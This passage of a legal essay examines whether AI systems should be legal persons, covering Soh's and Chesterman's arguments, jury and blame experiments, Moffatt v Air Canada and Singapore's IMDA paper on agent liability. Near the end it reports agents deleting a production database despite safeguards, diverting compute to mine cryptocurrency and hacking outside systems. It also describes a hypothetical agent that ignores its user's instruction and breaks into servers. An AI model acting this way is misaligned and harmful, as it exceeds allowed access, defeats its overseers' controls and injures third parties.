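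If the owner is insolvent, the victim knows whom to sue, but the owner has no money. Separate personality would have one advantage here, because the owner's bank and other creditors could claim a share of the €6,000 if it belonged to the owner, but not if it belonged to the program. Lawyers can already set money aside for particular claimants through a trust or an insurance policy, though, so this advantage doesn't require a new kind of legal person.

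Instrumental arguments therefore need not depend on the mistake Soh attributes to them, at least where the owner is missing or bankrupt. His conclusion still holds in these cases because cheaper legal tools do the same job, though that is not the reason he gives.

### Objections about money and incentives

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, concedes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons. On the view of company law that best fits what courts and legislatures do, a company is a person because the law makes it one, and the law could do the same for a machine. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify". But Chesterman doubts that anyone has given a sufficient reason to make AI systems legal persons.

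Soh first considers the ability to be sued. An electronic person with only duties could not pay damages, because it could not own anything. A central fund could pay them instead, but that is close to compulsory insurance, and the personality would be "a mere formality". If the electronic person did own property and paid its own damages, it would take over liability that humans and companies now bear, which would give them an incentive to shift their risks onto it.

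A delivery firm might have 100 robots, each an electronic person with €10,000 in assets. Suppose one of them injures a cyclist, whose damages come to €200,000. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist gets €10,000 and the firm keeps its profits, whereas today the cyclist could sue the firm.

Companies can shield people in the same way, and Chesterman notes that the law tolerates this to encourage investment. As safeguards, the law requires a company to disclose its limited liability in its name, such as with "Ltd", and occasionally allows courts to disregard the company and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. A legislature could extend veil-piercing to electronic persons. But Chesterman observes that if a human could manipulate an AI system to avoid liability, that would suggest the system did not deserve a separate personality.

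Other critics of the 2017 proposal stress that a legal person may have duties nobody can enforce. It may be accountable but have no money, or have plenty of money but answer to no one. In either case, the people who deal with it lose protection they have now. These critics think a legal system exists to serve the people already in it, so they would accept that loss only for a compelling moral reason, and they do not see one.

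Existing law might already allow the danger of a wealthy legal person that answers to no one. Chesterman describes a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that loopholes in American business law would allow someone to form a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this takes a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law, but it would give an AI system much of what legal personality offers without any legislature deciding to grant it.

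Chesterman finds the other supposed benefits equally weak. Trading algorithms already make contracts with each other on behalf of ordinary persons. Criminal punishment would add little. A fine deters a company by influencing its managers, but it would influence an AI system only if someone had programmed the system to maximise economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. The authorities can take a dangerous system out of use by recalling the product or revoking a licence, much as they can have a vicious dog put down without convicting it of a crime.

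### If AI systems became truly autonomous

Soh and the signatories of the 2018 letter rely on a description of current technology. If an AI system did govern itself, the signatories could no longer say that its advocates overvalued it, and Soh accepts that he could no longer call treating it as an actor an error of attribution.

His account of control in tort law would still hold. The council in *Armes* was liable for foster parents who were as autonomous as anyone. A company that releases a self-governing machine, monitors it and can withdraw it is in much the same position as the council. Courts could therefore still make the company pay, and victims would still not need the machine to be a legal person. Courts would be unable to do this only if the machine had escaped everyone's control.

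Chesterman's worry about shields would still apply too, because an owner can underfund a self-governing machine as easily as a simple one. It would weaken if the machine had no owner and had earned its own assets, since nobody would then be using it as a shield. His doubts about deterrence would also weaken, because a machine that wanted to keep its money would have a reason to avoid fines. The signatories' complaint that a robot has no human to direct it would lose force as well if the robot could instruct its own lawyer.

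None of these objections would answer Hubbard. If a machine had a sense of self and a plan for its life, the risk of somebody exploiting its legal status to avoid a debt would be a poor reason to keep it as property. Chesterman himself recalls that the law denied slaves and women full personality for centuries, and he allows that machines truly indistinguishable from humans might one day claim the same status. But autonomy alone would not be enough, because Hubbard requires a sense of self, and Koops and colleagues require self-consciousness for full personality. A machine could conceivably set its own goals without having either. Soh would then be wrong about how the machine works, but it would still not qualify as a person on either test.

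## Where the positions divide, and what the evidence shows

Several of Soh's claims can be tested against evidence. He says that the way people describe an AI system influences whom they hold responsible, that human choices determine what today's systems do, and that somebody can usually be held liable under existing law. The relevant evidence includes psychologists' experiments on blame, changes in AI agents since he wrote, and the ways courts and legislatures have begun to deal with the harm AI causes.

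### Descriptions and blame

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500. Christie's publicity described the picture as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, a Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused.

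Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether such language matters. Participants read one of two randomly assigned versions of a short story about the making of an AI picture. One described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist in its own right. Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. When they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, they also assigned a larger share to the technologist and a smaller share to the artist.

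This supports Soh's claim that the way a machine is described affects who is held responsible, but not his warning that describing machines as autonomous protects the companies that make them. Here, that description reduced the user's share of responsibility and increased the maker's.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a story closer to a lawsuit. A chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. About half of the 122 students read a version in which Dr. A.I. "made an error", and the rest read one that presented the chatbot as the company's instrument. Petersen and Almor conclude that the first wording made students hold the company less responsible. Yet the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with that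 wording, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69. The effect they report appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for the students' experience with AI, so the study gives Soh only weak support.

In the largest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), human-like wording made little or no difference to how people ranked responsibility for harms involving AI. The study analysed responses from 815 people, of whom 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about AI with or without such wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer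 the wrong opening hours.

The other 97 participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society after reading warnings about AI disasters, so a single reading could change some views. But the warnings did not noticeably change how much responsibility participants assigned to users and developers, so those rankings may be hard to change.

Hou's result may conflict with Epstein's because Epstein's participants assessed the system they had just read about, while Hou's participants read general articles and then assessed other systems. A judge hearing evidence about a particular product is more like one of Epstein's participants. But none of these experiments tested judges, who also hear the other side's description.

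People also respond to what an AI system does, whatever words describe it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used stories in which the harm was always theft from bank accounts but varied who had decided on it. When the user told the AI to steal, participants on average gave the user 87 out of 100 for blame and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose theft, the user got 50 and the AI 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a similar pattern for a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the responsibility participants assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

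A situationist could call this the fundamental attribution error again, because participants blamed the machine without asking who had equipped it to steal. Carro and Lagnado tested something close to this by adding a developer who had skipped the security tests. As Soh would hope, participants saw the developer as a major cause. They also lowered their ratings of the user, but they hardly changed their ratings of the AI, so drawing attention to the developer didn't stop them from blaming the machine.

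### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A court cannot assign fault to something that isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

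Three jurors in the manuscript case each initially assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows how each juror reassigned the AI's 15 per cent, and what the victim would recover for a $100,000 loss if each defendant paid only its own share. For comparison, the first row shows a case the experiment did not include, in which the AI is a legal person with no money.

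| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a penniless legal person | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 |
| Juror gives the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Juror scales up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Juror shifts blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Many of these jurors had only scaled up everyone else's share. In 26 verdicts, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share than scaling up would explain.

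Denying AI systems personality therefore does not ensure that the company behind them pays. But personality would not have helped these victims either, unless the AI had money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception for AI cases that would let a victim collect the full award from any careless deployer or user. In the last row, the victim would still lose 25 per cent for their own supposed fault but could recover the other $75,000 even if the user had no money.

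The jurors' reasons give Soh mixed support. One juror used exactly the reasoning he criticises, giving the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and finding no separate fault in the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Overall, though, jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day blamed the AI only slightly more, if at all. People may blame a machine simply because it was the last thing to act before the harm.

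### Choosing a description

Soh (2025), in *AI characterisations and their legal implications*, argues that lawyers will always have several plausible descriptions of AI to choose from. Any description depends on the describer's perspective, particularly when the subject is intangible. Even computer scientists rely on inexact human metaphors, and it is hard to say how autonomous a given system is. Soh asks regulators and judges to choose descriptions more deliberately, with the intended legal outcome in mind.

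Soh's 2025 advice does not fit easily with his 2023 article, in which he argued that the situational description was more accurate and complained that people manipulate descriptions to get the result they want. A judge who decides that Google should not pay, and then calls its search engine autonomous, seems to be following the 2025 advice.

One can reconcile the two by separating how a system works from what it counts as in law. A judge can be wrong about whether a developer trained a car's software only on daylight images, because that is a question of fact. But EU legislators could classify the software as a "product" without discovering anything new about software. On this reading, judges may choose a classification for its consequences, but they may not support it with false claims about the technology. They should also state those consequences so that an appeal court can examine them.

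That reading weakens the 2023 argument against personality. A legislature that made AI systems legal persons would also be choosing a classification, and it could do so without claiming that they have minds, as legislatures do with companies. Soh could not then object that the legislature had misunderstood the technology. He would have to show that personality has worse consequences than the alternatives, which is how Chesterman argues.

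### AI agents and the premises of 2022

*Legal Studies* accepted Soh's article six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He assumed that AI systems can do only what people have programmed them to do, and that a trained system always gives the same output for the same input.

The assumption about outputs does not fit most AI agents. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes agents as generally non-deterministic for this reason, although many also contain ordinary rule-based code. But randomness does not make an agent self-governing, and unpredictability does not by itself remove legal responsibility, since a casino must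 pay roulette winners even though nobody can predict where the ball will land.

The randomness does make some legal rules harder to apply. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch on a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, argued that the sales did not bind it because B2C2 had known of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, found that he had not known of the mistake, and upheld the sales. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. IMDA's working group thought it unclear whether courts could use it for an agent that makes choices its programmer never contemplated.

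Soh's assumption about programming can mean two things. If it means that everything a system does results from its code, training and inputs, it is still true. But it would be true of any computer program, however capable, so it cannot show that agents lack autonomy. If it means that a system does only what somebody specified, it is now false. Soh's recidivism formula could not propose a law to reduce violent crime, but an agent today can draft one and email it to a legislator.

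Agents have also done things the people in charge of them did not want. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

The situationist reply is that somebody chose to make each of these things possible. A coding agent cannot delete a database that nobody has connected it to. Some members of IMDA's group similarly noted that the degree of autonomy can be a design choice, for instance when a company gives an agent a web-browsing tool, and that whoever grants more autonomy may also be accepting the risk of unintended behaviour.

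This is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it explains only why the agent could delete the database, not why it did. Two agents with the same tools and instructions may behave differently because their developers trained them differently, and it seems natural to call that a difference in disposition. Soh can answer that the developers produced the disposition. But they may not have intended or understood it, so it goes too far to say that their choices dictate what the agent does. Soh's 2021 account of control is easier to defend, because it requires only that the developers were in a position to determine the risk.

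*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, shows that attribution does not depend on Soh's description of the technology. Gervais and Nay tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They argue that agents form plans and intermediate goals that nobody specified, and that courts should sometimes treat such conduct as intentional. Yet they too reject personality, because the law can attribute the conduct to human principals. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and the intention to be bound comes from the decision to use the system for such transactions. If Gervais and Nay are right, Soh could give up much of his technical argument and keep his conclusion.

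### Blaming the chatbot in court

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

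Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

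The tribunal did not need a theory of AI to reach this result. It was also an easy case, because Moffatt knew which company he had dealt with, the company could pay, and the chatbot had only given him wrong information. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

California has gone further by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This fits Soh's view that courts should look at the people who shaped a system's behaviour, whether or not it was autonomous. But the statute removes only that defence. The victim still has to establish a claim, such as negligence, and the defendant may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

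### Harm despite everyone's care

IMDA's working group considered what happens when those other arguments succeed. It had more than 20 members from Singapore's legal community, drawn from government, universities, private practice and industry, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Soh and Chesterman were both members, but the paper does not record who held which view, so one cannot attribute its conclusions to either.

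The group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. Most members thought the common law, such as contract and negligence, could handle many cases, though courts might have to adapt it. They also expected victims to have serious trouble with proof and cost. One company may supply the model, another the tools and a third the finished agent, and the victim may be unable to find out which made the mistake.

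A claim can succeed even if the AI's behaviour was unpredictable. As with the Tesla that hit a barrier, the type of harm has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens usually doesn't. The group's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss. If an agent caused an unforeseeable type of harm, though, perhaps nobody would be liable.

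The group tested these rules on a hypothetical. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that a company sells to the public. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive, and one night she leaves it to book a place in a popular class. Without asking her, the agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers. The provider loses money, strangers' personal data leaks, and some of them have their identities stolen. The company's terms of use say that Alice is responsible for whatever the agent does.

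Those terms do not bind the strangers, who never agreed to them, but suing in negligence is difficult too. The company had no dealings with them, and a court may hesitate to find that it owed a duty of care to the whole world. Even if the court found a duty, the company may have tested the agent properly and warned of its limits. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and nobody can expect her to watch the agent all night. The tool that operated the browser worked as its maker intended. A court might also decide that a break-in was too remote a consequence of selling a booking assistant. The group accepted that the harm could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

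The strangers can find plenty of people to sue but may be unable to show that any of them was at fault. Rivers suggests giving the machine a legal duty, so that the company is liable for it as an employer would be for an employee. This would help the strangers only if courts could work out how a reasonable booking assistant behaves. Strict liability for the company would avoid that question.

The group disagreed about strict liability. Supporters said it would spare victims from tracing a fault through several companies' systems. In one version, a single company would pay the victim first and then recover contributions from the others. Opponents feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, that users would become careless, and that a developer who had invested in safety would be treated no better than one who had not. Others replied that even a careful developer had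 released the agent knowing it was unpredictable. Possible compromises included a cap on damages and a rule limited to high-risk uses or sales to consumers. The group did not choose among them and listed responsibility for unforeseeable actions as a question for further study.
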